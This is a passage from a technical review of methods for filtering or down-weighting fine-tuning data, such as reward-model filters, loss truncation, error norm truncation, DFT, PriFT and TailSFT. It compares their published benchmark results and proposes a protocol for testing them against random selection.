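The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the subset's cluster shares and the pool's is zero when the shares are identical. If two clusters each hold half of the pool, a subset split 90 to 10 between them has a divergence of 0.10, while one split 52 to 48, as a random draw might be, has one of 0.0002. Across two models and three datasets, the correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets that resembled the pool less tended to give less accurate models.

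Pandia and colleagues then selected one example from each of many clusters, without using any difficulty score. This matched or slightly beat random selection on the three datasets, and it beat all other methods on the more varied Tülu 3 data. The three datasets contain multiple-choice questions with short answers, so they are a poor test of whether a filter can remove bad prose. Covering the whole pool isn't always desirable either, since if 10 per cent of the pool's examples are bad, a perfectly representative subset will have the same proportion of bad examples.

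A simple compromise is to choose part of the dataset at random. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compares a dataset of only top-scoring examples with one that is half top-scoring and half random. The mixed dataset did better in three of five instruction-tuning setups.

### Filters that judge the answer

*ZGCM-1* argues for strict filtering based on a much larger experiment, which compared copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on three versions of one data pool. The first version had only format fixes and basic structural checks. The second also left out examples marked for review or deletion, and the third kept only those that passed the strictest checks of quality, style and capability.

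| Benchmark | Minimal processing | Broader filtering | Strictest filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 2.08 million | 1.833 million | 1.145 million |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 72.64 | 71.20 | 71.94 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 74.12 | 77.63 | 75.43 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 58.49 | 65.08 | 68.59 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 72.63 | 70.60 | 71.50 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 73.78 | 65.00 | 67.56 |
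| Coding (MBPP+) | 55.03 | 58.36 | 57.94 |
| Mean | 67.78 | 67.98 | 68.83 |

The strictest filter removed 45 per cent of the examples and raised the mean score by about one point. The developers conclude that quality matters more than volume, but the gain depends on a single benchmark, difficult reasoning. When that benchmark is excluded, the filter lowers the mean from 69.6 to 68.9. The HumanEval+ score fell by 6.2 points, which fits the earlier finding from Llama 3 that strict filters can remove useful coding examples.

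The experiment did not include a random subset of 1.145 million examples, and the developers report no repeated runs. The filter may also have changed the mix of tasks, which could explain why reasoning improved while one coding score fell. A random subset with the same mix of tasks as the filtered set would have shown how much of the change came from judging individual answers. The experiment does show that the developers could discard almost half of this pool without lowering the average score.

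In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) compared a subset chosen by a reward model with a random one, but only for tool calling, where a model answers a request by calling a function such as a weather service. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model to prefer correct calls, used it to rank 16,000 examples from other datasets, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the top half.

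| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | All 16,000 | Random 8,000 | Top 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 49.6 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 55.4 |
| ToolAlpaca | 38.0 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| NexusRaven | 64.8 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 72.0 |
| API-Bank, level 1 | 67.9 | 57.4 | 49.9 | 63.7 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 66.2 | 63.5 | 54.1 | 66.2 |
| Seal-Tools | 37.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 73.7 |
| Average | 54.0 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 62.5 |

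The filtered set beat the random one by 4.1 points and the full set by 1.5. The whole advantage over random came from the two API-Bank tests. On the other four, the random subset averaged 61.7 and the filtered one 61.3. Fine-tuning never improved the API-Bank scores, so the filter helped by preventing damage. Agarwal and colleagues report one result for each dataset, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain with a different seed. A tool call is also easier to judge than a paragraph of advice, because its function and values are either right or wrong.

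A filter for more general data did well when it combined quality scores with variety. Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, chose 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000. They sorted the examples into seven task types and used four quality scorers, some shared between types. For example, they scored mathematics with a reward model that checks every step, and took the lowest step's score. They multiplied quality by difficulty, then picked the best example from each cluster while keeping a fixed share for each task type.

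Mirza and colleagues' method beat random selection, selection of the longest answers and training on the whole pool, averaged over five base models and 13 benchmarks. When they skewed the pool so that two task types supplied 96 per cent of it, the method selected a more even mix, but the model trained on that mix did no better than one trained on a random subset.

### Why the results differ

Results disagree partly because the methods keep very different shares of the data. Most of the methods that lost to random selection kept only 0.2 to 5 per cent of a pool, and at that size a small bias in the score can determine nearly everything that remains. A reward-model filter with k = 80 per cent only has to find examples that are worse than most, and it keeps much more of the pool's variety. The failures of methods that keep so little are therefore weak evidence against it.

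How much filtering improves on random selection also depends on the pool. Alpaca is small, comes from a single source and contains many errors, so filtering has more room to help. In *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026), random subsets of 5 to 15 per cent of Alpaca often did worse than the full dataset, while selected subsets of the same size often matched or beat the full dataset. When a pool is larger and draws on many sources, selection can remove more of its variety. In *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (2026), random selection of 10,000 examples for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model beat every method except the paper's own, which selects examples across the range of abilities the model needs.

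Example length can also distort a comparison. Most methods did better with WildChat than with OpenHermes, although Xia and colleagues expected OpenHermes to be the cleaner pool. WildChat examples average 1,142 tokens and OpenHermes examples 354, so 10,000 examples from WildChat contain about three times as much text. When Xia and colleagues selected by length within clusters of OpenHermes, Llama 3 averaged 56.2, above all five random subsets, but Qwen2 showed no clear gain.

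Finally, the true effect of a good filter may be small. In the corruption experiments described earlier, making 20 per cent of the answers wrong lowered scores by about 7 per cent. If harm is proportional to the share of bad examples, cutting that share from 10 to 5 per cent would raise a score of 60 by about one point. With the noise that Xia and colleagues observed, detecting that gain would take 14 runs on each dataset, but most studies report one to three. A tie with random selection or a one-point gain from a single run is therefore only weak evidence about whether a filter works.

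### A test protocol

A more sensitive first test is to train one model on the examples the filter removed and another on a random set of the same size. In the invented pool, 30.5 per cent of the 20,000 removed examples are bad, compared with 10 per cent of a random 20,000. This gap of about 20 points is wider than the 5-point gap between the filtered set and a random 80,000, and the runs are shorter. If the two models are equally good, the filter probably isn't finding much that is harmful.

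*CrowdSelect* (2025) shows why the low end of a ranking is worth testing. It ranks examples by three measures and trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the highest- or lowest-ranked ones. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 74.4 when trained on a random subset, 80.5 when trained on the examples ranked most difficult, and 76.5 when trained on those ranked least difficult. Both ends of the other two rankings also beat the random subset. Either the random subset happened to be unusually weak, or part of the gain was unrelated to what the rankings measure.

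If the filter passes this first test, a full comparison can follow these steps:

1. Before training, fix the filter, k, the benchmarks and the smallest improvement that would justify using the filter.
2. Prepare the full pool, the filtered set, a random subset of the same size, and a second random subset that matches the filtered set's sources, task types and answer tokens. If a few sources dominate the pool, add a subset balanced by source.
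3. Train the same base model on each set with the same settings. Compare the filtered set with the full pool at equal passes and at equal training steps, and add a random set enlarged by whatever the scoring compute would have paid for.
4. Repeat every run with several seeds, drawing new random subsets each time. Use the first few runs to estimate σ, then calculate how many are needed.
5. Report each benchmark separately, including coding, factual accuracy, flattery and hard prompts. Don't let the reward model that chose the data also grade the results, because it would reward its own preferences.
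6. If the model will go through reinforcement learning, repeat the main comparison after that stage.

The last step matters because the ranking of datasets can change after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that training on the shortest examples raised scores faster during SFT than training on random ones, but the short examples weren't the best preparation for reinforcement learning.

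The decision to keep the filter should depend on how the filtered set compares with the matched random subset. If the filtered set beats the plain random subset but only ties with the matched one, the developer can get the same benefit by changing the mix of sources, without scoring every example. If it beats both but loses to the full pool, the scores are useful and k is probably too low.

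## Skipping or down-weighting improbable examples during training

The filters tested so far fix each example's weight before training starts. A developer can instead set the weights during training, using the loss already computed for each example. The simplest version skips the examples with the highest loss. It needs no reward model, but it works only if bad examples are less probable than good ones, and many bad examples are not.

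### Why log loss is sensitive to outliers

The ordinary SFT loss, log loss, has no upper limit. Halving the probability of an answer adds 0.69 to its loss, however small the probability already is. A model can therefore reach a low total loss only by giving some probability to every answer in the pool, including the bad ones.

*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to data with a main cluster and a separate cluster of invalid points. Minimising log loss stretches the curve to cover both clusters and puts its peak between them, so the model's most likely output is one that almost never occurs in the data.

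The gradient of the loss for an answer with probability p is −(1/p)∇p. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* that the factor 1/p lets a noisy answer cause a very large update. For a single token, the effect is milder than 1/p alone would imply, because ∇p shrinks along with p, but the least probable tokens still have the strongest effect on the update.

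This emphasis on improbable targets also makes learning fast. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) compares log loss with mean absolute error, whose gradient lacks the factor 1/p. In theory, mean absolute error is more robust to wrong labels. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, its best accuracy in 2,000 passes over the data was 38.3 per cent, while log loss reached 39.9 per cent after seven passes. Every method below trades some of that speed for resistance to noise.

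Log loss also depends on exact wording. In *Don't Take It Literally*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) shuffled, repeated or blanked out words in target sentences and found that a fixed translation model's loss rose sharply after only a few edits. A good answer in an unexpected order can therefore look as improbable as a bad one.

### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto looked for a link between high loss and bad data in Gigaword, a dataset that pairs the openings of news articles with their headlines. They read 300 headlines and found that 35 per cent contained facts missing from the text, such as a Thursday arrival for a Microsoft upgrade when the text gave no day. A model can reproduce such a headline only by inventing facts. The headlines with missing facts had a mean loss of 34.3, summed over their tokens, compared with 20.5 for the others. More than 80 per cent of the headlines with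 a loss above 40 contained facts missing from the text.

Their method, loss truncation, skips a fraction c of the examples:

1. Train on everything with the ordinary loss. This is the warm-up.
2. Record the losses of recent examples and find their 1 − c quantile, the value that a fraction c of them exceed.
3. In each new batch, set the loss of every example above that value to zero, and update the model on the rest.
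4. Recompute the quantile at regular intervals.

Kang and Hashimoto recomputed the loss cutoff every 10,000 examples from the last 10,000 losses, and the warm-up took half of their 200,000 training steps. They give two reasons for the warm-up: an untrained model's losses are a poor indicator of quality, so early truncation would drop valid examples, and the model can still learn how headlines sound from one that contains an invented fact.

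The decision to skip an example is temporary, whereas an offline filter removes the example permanently. Suppose the threshold is 2.1 and an example has a loss of 2.3. The example has no effect on this update, but if training on similar examples lowers its loss to 1.8 by the next pass, it will contribute to the update then.

### What the guarantee covers

Kang and Hashimoto justify truncation with the total variation distance (TV), which measures how well the best possible judge could tell the model's answers from those in the data. If an answer is equally likely to come from either, the judge guesses its source correctly with probability (1 + TV) / 2, which is 50 per cent when TV is 0 and 60 per cent when it is 0.2. Unlike log loss, TV has a maximum of 1, so a few outliers can change it only slightly.

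TV is hard to minimise directly, but log loss can stand in for it. Let p_ref be the distribution of answers in the data, p_t what remains of it after removing any fraction c, and p̂ the model's distribution. Then

TV(p̂, p_ref)² ≤ ½ KL(p_t ‖ p̂) + 2c + c².

Training on the remaining examples with log loss lowers the KL term. The proof uses total variation distance (TV). Removing a fraction c of the data moves its distribution by at most c, so the model's distance from all the data is at most its distance from the remaining data plus c. Squaring that sum gives three terms. Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ ½ KL, bounds the first, the second is at most 2c because TV never exceeds 1, and the third is c².

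Suppose a model reproduces 90 per cent of the data perfectly and gives the other 10 per cent zero probability. Its true TV is 0.1. Without truncation, the KL term is infinite, so the inequality gives no useful limit on TV. With c = 0.1, the KL term is zero and the limit is √0.21, or about 0.46, which is finite but far above the true value.

The inequality holds whichever examples the developer removes, so it gives no reason to remove the ones with the highest loss. It also measures closeness to the whole dataset, including the bad examples. The argument for removing high-loss examples depends on observations like those in the headline study, and those observations may not hold for another dataset.

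### How well it works

On the headline-writing task, ordinary sampling from the model trained with truncation scored 0.70 for quality, compared with 0.58 after standard training, but diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88. When the task was writing restaurant descriptions from structured data, truncation raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, from 0.64 to 0.72.

Crowd workers also rated how well the articles supported the headlines. Truncation scored 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for the standard model with its best decoding method. But this version of the method also sampled many headlines and picked one from the most probable tenth. Kang and Hashimoto did not apply that step to the standard model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from truncation. They also note that the method favours headlines that are easy to predict. That helps when the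 surprising part of a headline is an invented fact, but in a set of chat data the surprising answers include the hard examples.

In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) tested loss truncation on five datasets for summarising or simplifying text. They fine-tuned BART, an older pretrained model, and counted how many outputs contained a name, date, number or medical condition that was missing from the source. They also tried a variant in which only the losses on these types of words determine which examples to skip.

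| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Names and numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| ASSET (general sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| XSum (news) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

Truncation helped on every dataset, but only slightly on three of them. Flores and Cohan attribute the small gains to how similar the losses were. Before fine-tuning, examples with unsupported names had about the same loss as the others. After one pass their loss was higher, but on XSum it averaged only 0.049, compared with 0.043 for the others, and the two distributions overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

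One wrong name barely changes the loss of a long answer. Suppose a 400-token answer has an average loss of 0.5 per token. If a wrong surname raises one token's loss from 0.1 to 4.6, the average rises only to 0.511. Measuring the loss on names alone avoids this dilution. On Cochrane, unsupported names had a loss of 1.59 per token, compared with 0.33 for supported names. On XSum, unsupported names had the lower loss, 0.95 compared with 1.35. They were easier for the model to predict, so a rule that skips high losses could not have caught them.

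Some of the improvement may also come from summaries containing less information, since a summary with few names has few chances to get one wrong. On Cochrane, overlap with the reference summaries fell from 44.7 after ordinary training to 37.6 with truncation and 21.8 with the names-only variant. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023) reports that as loss truncation made summaries more factual, they contained fewer new phrases and more text copied from the source. Skipping the easy tokens instead reduces copying, and *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) used it for that purpose.

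Truncation can also favour short answers, because Kang and Hashimoto, like Flores and Cohan, sum the loss over tokens. In the earlier example, 30,000 answers have 50 tokens, 40,000 have 200 and 30,000 have 500. If every answer has the same average loss per token and c = 10 per cent, all 10,000 skipped examples come from the longest band. The mean length of the answers used for training falls from 245 to 217 tokens, so the model will probably write shorter answers. Headlines are all short, so this matters less for them than for a chat pool.

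### Weighting single tokens

Skipping a whole answer because of one wrong name also discards everything the answer got right. Several methods therefore weight each token separately. Ji and colleagues' method, TaiLr, multiplies the loss of a token with current probability p by

w = p / (γ + (1 − γ)p).

The software treats w as a constant, so training cannot lower the loss by changing the weight. Every weight is 1 when γ = 0, which makes training ordinary SFT, and the weight equals p when γ = 1.

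Ji and colleagues derive the formula from TV. Calculating TV exactly requires the true probability of every token, which is unknown, so they substitute a mixture that gives a share γ to the token in the data and 1 − γ to the model's predictions. A high γ makes the estimate noisy wherever many continuations are possible, but lowering it means relying more on the model, which is a poor guide early in training. Ji and colleagues also set a minimum weight, because nearly every token is improbable under the model at the start.

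A low probability can have several causes, and TaiLr treats them all alike. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, distinguish three: the text could continue in many valid ways, the model has not learned enough yet, or the data is wrong. They separate the last from the others by looking at where the rest of the probability went. If q_v is the probability of each other token v, the error norm is

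e = √((1 − p)² + Σ q_v²).

Suppose the model gives the token in the data a probability of 0.01. The loss is 4.61 however the remaining 0.99 is distributed, but the norm e is 0.995 if the remainder is spread evenly over 99 alternatives and 1.400 if it is all on one. A threshold between these two values keeps the token when the model is uncertain and skips it when the model puts nearly all its probability on a different token.

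In the *Middlemarch* example, a model that has learned who wrote the novel gives "George" a high probability, so "Charlotte" has a high error norm and is skipped. A model that hasn't learned this spreads probability over many names, so "Charlotte" has a lower error norm and the model learns the error. Error norm truncation can also do harm when a model confidently predicts a popular misconception, because the correct answer then has the high error norm and is skipped.

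Li and colleagues labelled the invented words in Kang and Hashimoto's 300 headlines and found that the error norm separated them from the other words better than the loss did. They then trained English-to-French translation models on a million clean pairs plus a varying number of bad ones. The French side of each bad pair was a copy of the English sentence in one test and the French sentence with its words shuffled in the other. The table gives BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100. Its percentages are the number of bad pairs relative to clean pairs, so "50%" means a third of the whole set is bad.

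| Method | Clean | 10% untranslated | 30% untranslated | 50% untranslated | 50% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.5 | 34.9 | 30.6 | 28.6 | 35.5 |
| Loss truncation | 36.5 | 33.2 | 31.5 | 29.4 | 35.7 |
| TaiLr | 36.6 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 30.3 | 36.2 |
| Error norm truncation | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 36.4 |

When 50 per cent of the pairs were untranslated, loss truncation recovered only 0.8 of the 7.9 points that ordinary training lost. Copying a sentence is easy to learn, so these pairs probably no longer had a high loss after the warm-up. Loss truncation could have the same problem with a chat pool in which thousands of answers share a fault. Error norm truncation recovered 3.8 points at 50 per cent, but when 10 per cent of the pairs were untranslated, all three methods did worse than ordinary training.

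The gains were smaller on a real dataset. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small pretrained models to summarise news, error norm truncation raised one model's overlap with reference summaries from 42.2 to 42.6 and left the other's at 43.5. TaiLr lowered both scores. Li and colleagues expect less benefit on clean, curated data.

### Dynamic fine-tuning

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach a similar rule by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. They rewrite the SFT gradient as if the model had sampled its own answers and received a reward of 1 for matching the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The rewritten gradient contains an extra factor of 1/p, where p is the model's probability of producing the demonstration, so improbable demonstrations count for more. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels this factor by multiplying each token's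 loss by that token's current probability.

That is the TaiLr weight with γ = 1. For a single token, the weighted loss has the same gradient as mean absolute error, up to a constant factor. Mean absolute error learned slowly on images but is workable here, probably because a pretrained model already gives most tokens a reasonable probability. The table compares the rules for two tokens. The pull on each token's logit is the weight times 1 − p.

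| Rule | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.01 | Pull at p = 0.9 | Pull at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| TaiLr, γ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| TaiLr, γ = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| DFT | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Ordinary SFT pushes the improbable token up ten times as hard as the probable one, while DFT pushes the improbable token up only about a ninth as hard as the probable one. DFT pushes hardest on tokens with a probability of 0.5.

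Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model averaged 15.9 per cent on five benchmarks before fine-tuning, 18.0 after ordinary SFT and 31.6 after DFT. The other four models also averaged higher after DFT than after SFT. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.2 per cent before fine-tuning, 54.9 after SFT and 67.7 after DFT.

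Weighting whole answers by their probability did not work, leaving the mathematics average at 15.8. The probability of a long answer is far too small to serve as a weight. Even if each of 400 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

These results do not show that DFT removes errors. Wu and colleagues added no wrong answers to the data, and the tokens with the lowest probabilities after training were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. The model assigns low probability to facts it does not know, so DFT hardly trains on them. Wu and colleagues warn that the method may also work poorly on hard examples.

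### Weights that reinforce themselves

DFT has a further problem, because its weights depend on the model it is training. A token's weight nearly doubles when its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and shrinks by nine tenths when its probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001. *PriFT* measured this feedback by training a model on 10,000 medical questions with DFT and tracking the tokens of 64 held-out answers. The correlation between their current and original probabilities soon fell to about 0.8. Tokens that were likely under the pretrained model became almost certain, while the probabilities of those in the least likely fifths fell towards zero. Ordinary SFT caused a weaker version of the same drift.

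To fix this, PriFT takes the weights from a frozen copy of the model as it was before fine-tuning. One version uses the frozen copy's probability of each token as the weight. The other adds up the frozen copy's probabilities for all tokens that are no more likely than the one in the data, and gives that token a weight of 1 if the total is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For example, if four possible tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the second has a total of 0.6 and gets a weight of 1, while the third has a total of 0.3 and gets 0. The most likely token always gets a weight of 1, even if its own probability is low.

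The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, which answered each problem 16 times. The first column is the average accuracy, and the second is the share of problems the model solved at least once.

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| Ordinary SFT | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
| PriFT, frozen probability | 39.7% | 68.6% |
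| PriFT, keep or skip | 40.7% | 69.6% |

DFT made the model much more reliable on problems it could already solve, but reduced the range of problems it could solve. Part of DFT's advantage in Wu and colleagues' tests, which also averaged over 16 sampled answers, may therefore come from concentrating probability on fewer solutions. PriFT improved both measures. Its first version differs from DFT only in the source of the weights, which accounts for the 14.8-point difference between them in the second column.

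The frozen copy must be made before any of this training. When the researchers took it from a model that had already trained on 2,000 examples, much of the benefit disappeared. Computing the weights takes one extra forward pass over the data, which adds a third to the compute for one epoch of training and a sixth for two epochs. The developer can run this pass in advance and store one number per token.

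Freezing the weights does not help with facts to which the pretrained model assigns low probability, since those keep a low weight throughout training. An experiment in *PriFT* shows that ignoring improbable tokens can hurt performance. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 31.4 per cent on medical questions before training. Training only on the most probable half of the tokens, according to the frozen copy, lowered the score to 30.6, while training only on the least probable half raised it to 35.7. Ordinary SFT on all tokens gave 33.4. The improbable tokens may therefore be the most useful ones in a pool meant to teach new knowledge.

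### The invented pool at c = 10 per cent

Suppose we apply loss truncation with c = 10 per cent to the invented pool of 100,000 examples, and it removes 90 per cent of broken text, 20 per cent of unhelpful answers, 30 per cent of false ones and 5 per cent of flattering ones. Any fluent model assigns broken text a low probability. Vague or flattering answers use familiar phrases, so their loss is usually low.

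| Kind of example | In the pool | Skipped | Still trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad: broken text | 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 |
| Bad: fluent but unhelpful | 3,000 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Bad: factually wrong | 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 |
| Bad: flattering | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Good | 90,000 | 5,750 | 84,250 |
| All | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |

Truncation skips 4,250 bad examples and 5,750 good ones, so its precision and recall are both 42.5 per cent. The share of bad examples falls from 10 to 6.4 per cent. Its precision is higher than the reward filter's 30.5 per cent at k = 80 per cent, but almost two thirds of the bad examples it catches are broken text, which simple rules find with less computation.

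The good examples it skips are probably hard ones rather than typical ones, because hard examples are defined by their high loss. If all 5,750 came from the 9,000 hard examples, the model would miss 64 per cent of the hard examples in that pass. Skipping 10,000 examples at random would remove only about 900 hard ones.

### Settings and warning signs

The warm-up should last until the losses distinguish some bad examples from good ones, but not so long that the model memorises the bad ones. A pretrained model writes fluently from the start, so it needs less warm-up than the headline model did. Flores and Cohan's results suggest that it still needs some, since the losses in their datasets did not distinguish bad examples from good ones before fine-tuning. Chat models often train for only two or three passes over the data, so it seems sensible to start skipping examples during the first.

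The developer can use the labelled audit sample to check whether truncation is worth trying. After the warm-up, the developer computes the loss of all 400 labelled examples and counts the bad ones among the 40 with the highest loss. If 10 per cent of the pool is bad, about four of these 40 would be bad by chance, compared with 17 at the rates assumed above. A count close to four means loss is not a useful signal for this pool.

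Dividing each example's loss by its length stops truncation from targeting long answers, but truncation can then drop very short answers that are correct. A correct one-token answer with a probability of 0.01 has an average loss of 4.61, which a long answer almost never reaches. Computing a separate quantile for each length band avoids both problems. How the software averages the remaining losses can also affect answer length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, describes two runs that differed only in whether they averaged over all tokens in a batch or first within each answer. One run drifted towards concise answers and the other towards rambling ones.

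The audit also gives a starting value for c. If 10 per cent of the pool is bad and rules have already removed most of the broken text, c should be well below 10 per cent, because little of what truncation can catch is left. A developer who copies a published value should check in the code whether it is the share dropped or the share kept. Kang and Hashimoto define c as the share to drop and report using 0.6 for headlines, but in their tests scores were higher at 0.8 and 0.9, which suggests the numbers may be the share kept. Flores and Cohan likewise report an "80% truncate rate" but describe skipping losses above the 80th percentile.

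Most token weights are below 1, so they shrink the whole update, much as a lower learning rate would. A fair comparison with unweighted training requires rescaling the weights to average 1 or tuning the learning rate for both runs. PriFT's gains remained after such rescaling.

Unlike an offline filter, truncation leaves no list of the examples it excludes unless the developer creates one. The log should give each skipped example's identifier, source, length and loss, along with the training step. Reading a hundred skipped examples soon after the warm-up can reveal problems before the run has used much compute. If 2 per cent of one source is bad but truncation skips 30 per cent of it, the model is probably just unfamiliar with that language, format or subject. Other possible warning signs are that the model's answers get shorter or copy more from the prompt, that it solves fewer problems when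 given 16 attempts at each, or that it fails to learn facts in the training pool.

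## Telling a hard example from a bad one

Loss truncation skips the examples that the model fits worst. Other published rules skip or down-weight the examples it fits best, which gives the worst-fitted ones more influence. Either approach can be right, because a high loss can come from a faulty answer or, as with the base-7 conversion described earlier, from something the model has not learned yet.

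*Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) weights examples by self-influence, an estimate of how much training on an example would lower the model's loss on that same example. The method gives examples with high self-influence more weight in the first stage of training and less in the second. This order makes sense if most examples that are hard early on are just new to the model, and most of those that stay hard are noise.

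### Rules that favour poorly fitted examples

*Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining* (Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2025) compares three rules for weighting pretraining examples by their loss. Each rule rescales the losses to between −1 and 1 and turns them into scores.

| Rule | Lowest loss (−1) | −0.5 | Middle (0) | Highest loss (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
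| LinUpper | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Extremes | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Each example gets a weight proportional to e^(s/r), where s is a score based on its loss. The setting r starts high and falls during training, so the weights are nearly equal at first. At r = 1, an example with a score of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a score of 0. With models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters, rules that gave low-loss examples less weight tended to work best. LinUpper is one such rule, and it gives the same weight to all examples with losses above the middle so that a few outliers cannot dominate.

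Sow and colleagues also prove that such weights can speed up training if no example gets more than twice the average weight. However, the proof assumes that one setting of the parameters can minimise every example's loss at once. It also measures progress by the average loss on the training data, so learning a false answer counts as progress. Pretraining text also contains many near-copies, so a low loss often means redundancy, which is less common in a chat pool after deduplication. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework with an implementation of loss-based weights that developers can try on their own pool.

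Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning, described earlier, measures difficulty by the model's own attempts at a problem instead of by loss. Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Their 4-billion-parameter model solved 11 of the 2024 AIME competition problems (36.7 per cent) at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 8 (26.7 per cent) after ordinary SFT. A more informative test, with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, compared the method's weights with random weights that had the same average. The model scored 24.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark with the real weights and 21.4 per cent with the random ones, so the method does more than reduce the learning rate.

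The researchers had cleaned their questions by hand, and they list reliable checking and high-quality answers as requirements. If instead 10 per cent of the answer keys were wrong and the model already solved 80 per cent of the other problems, the sound examples would have an average weight of 0.2. The faulty ones would keep a weight of 1 as long as the model never produced the wrong answer in the key. They would then supply 36 per cent of the total weight, and their share would grow as the model improved.

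### TailSFT

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule designed for models that will later undergo reinforcement learning. In that stage the model attempts each problem several times and training reinforces the correct attempts, so if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 19 per cent chance of at least one success in four attempts, but at 1 per cent the chance is only 4 per cent. Ordinary SFT can reduce these chances by further raising the probability of answers the model already gives readily, at the expense of other correct answers.

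TailSFT works as follows:

1. Before training, record the base model's average loss per token on every example.
2. At each step, compute the current loss of every example in the batch and subtract its starting loss.
3. Skip the chosen fraction of the batch whose loss has fallen most.
4. Update the model on the rest with the ordinary loss.

Malladi and colleagues skip training examples according to how far their loss has fallen, so an example whose loss has gone from 2.0 to 0.8 is skipped before one that has gone from 0.9 to 0.6, even though the second now has the lower loss. They measure the fall because a single threshold would push all answers towards the same probability, and the base model's original preferences among correct answers are worth keeping. For a simplified case in which every training answer is correct, they prove that this rule, with the best setting, preserves correct answers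 at least as well as ordinary SFT or a fixed threshold.

They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on one mathematics dataset and three coding datasets, giving 18 dataset-benchmark pairs. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose in 15 pairs, while single-attempt accuracy rose in nine and fell in nine. The table shows results for some of the pairs, in per cent.

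| Training data and test | One attempt, SFT | One attempt, TailSFT | Once in 16, SFT | Once in 16, TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2, AIME | 3.7 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| BigCode, CruxEval-O | 4.2 | 13.2 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| BigCode, MBPP+ | 53.0 | 51.4 | 74.7 | 78.8 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 58.3 | 55.8 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, HumanEval+ | 54.8 | 51.9 | 86.0 | 83.2 |

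After reinforcement learning, the TailSFT models had single-attempt accuracy 1.2 to 3.9 points higher in all five comparisons. With OpenCodeInstruct, for example, TailSFT was 2.4 points behind on MBPP+ before reinforcement learning and 1.6 points ahead afterward.

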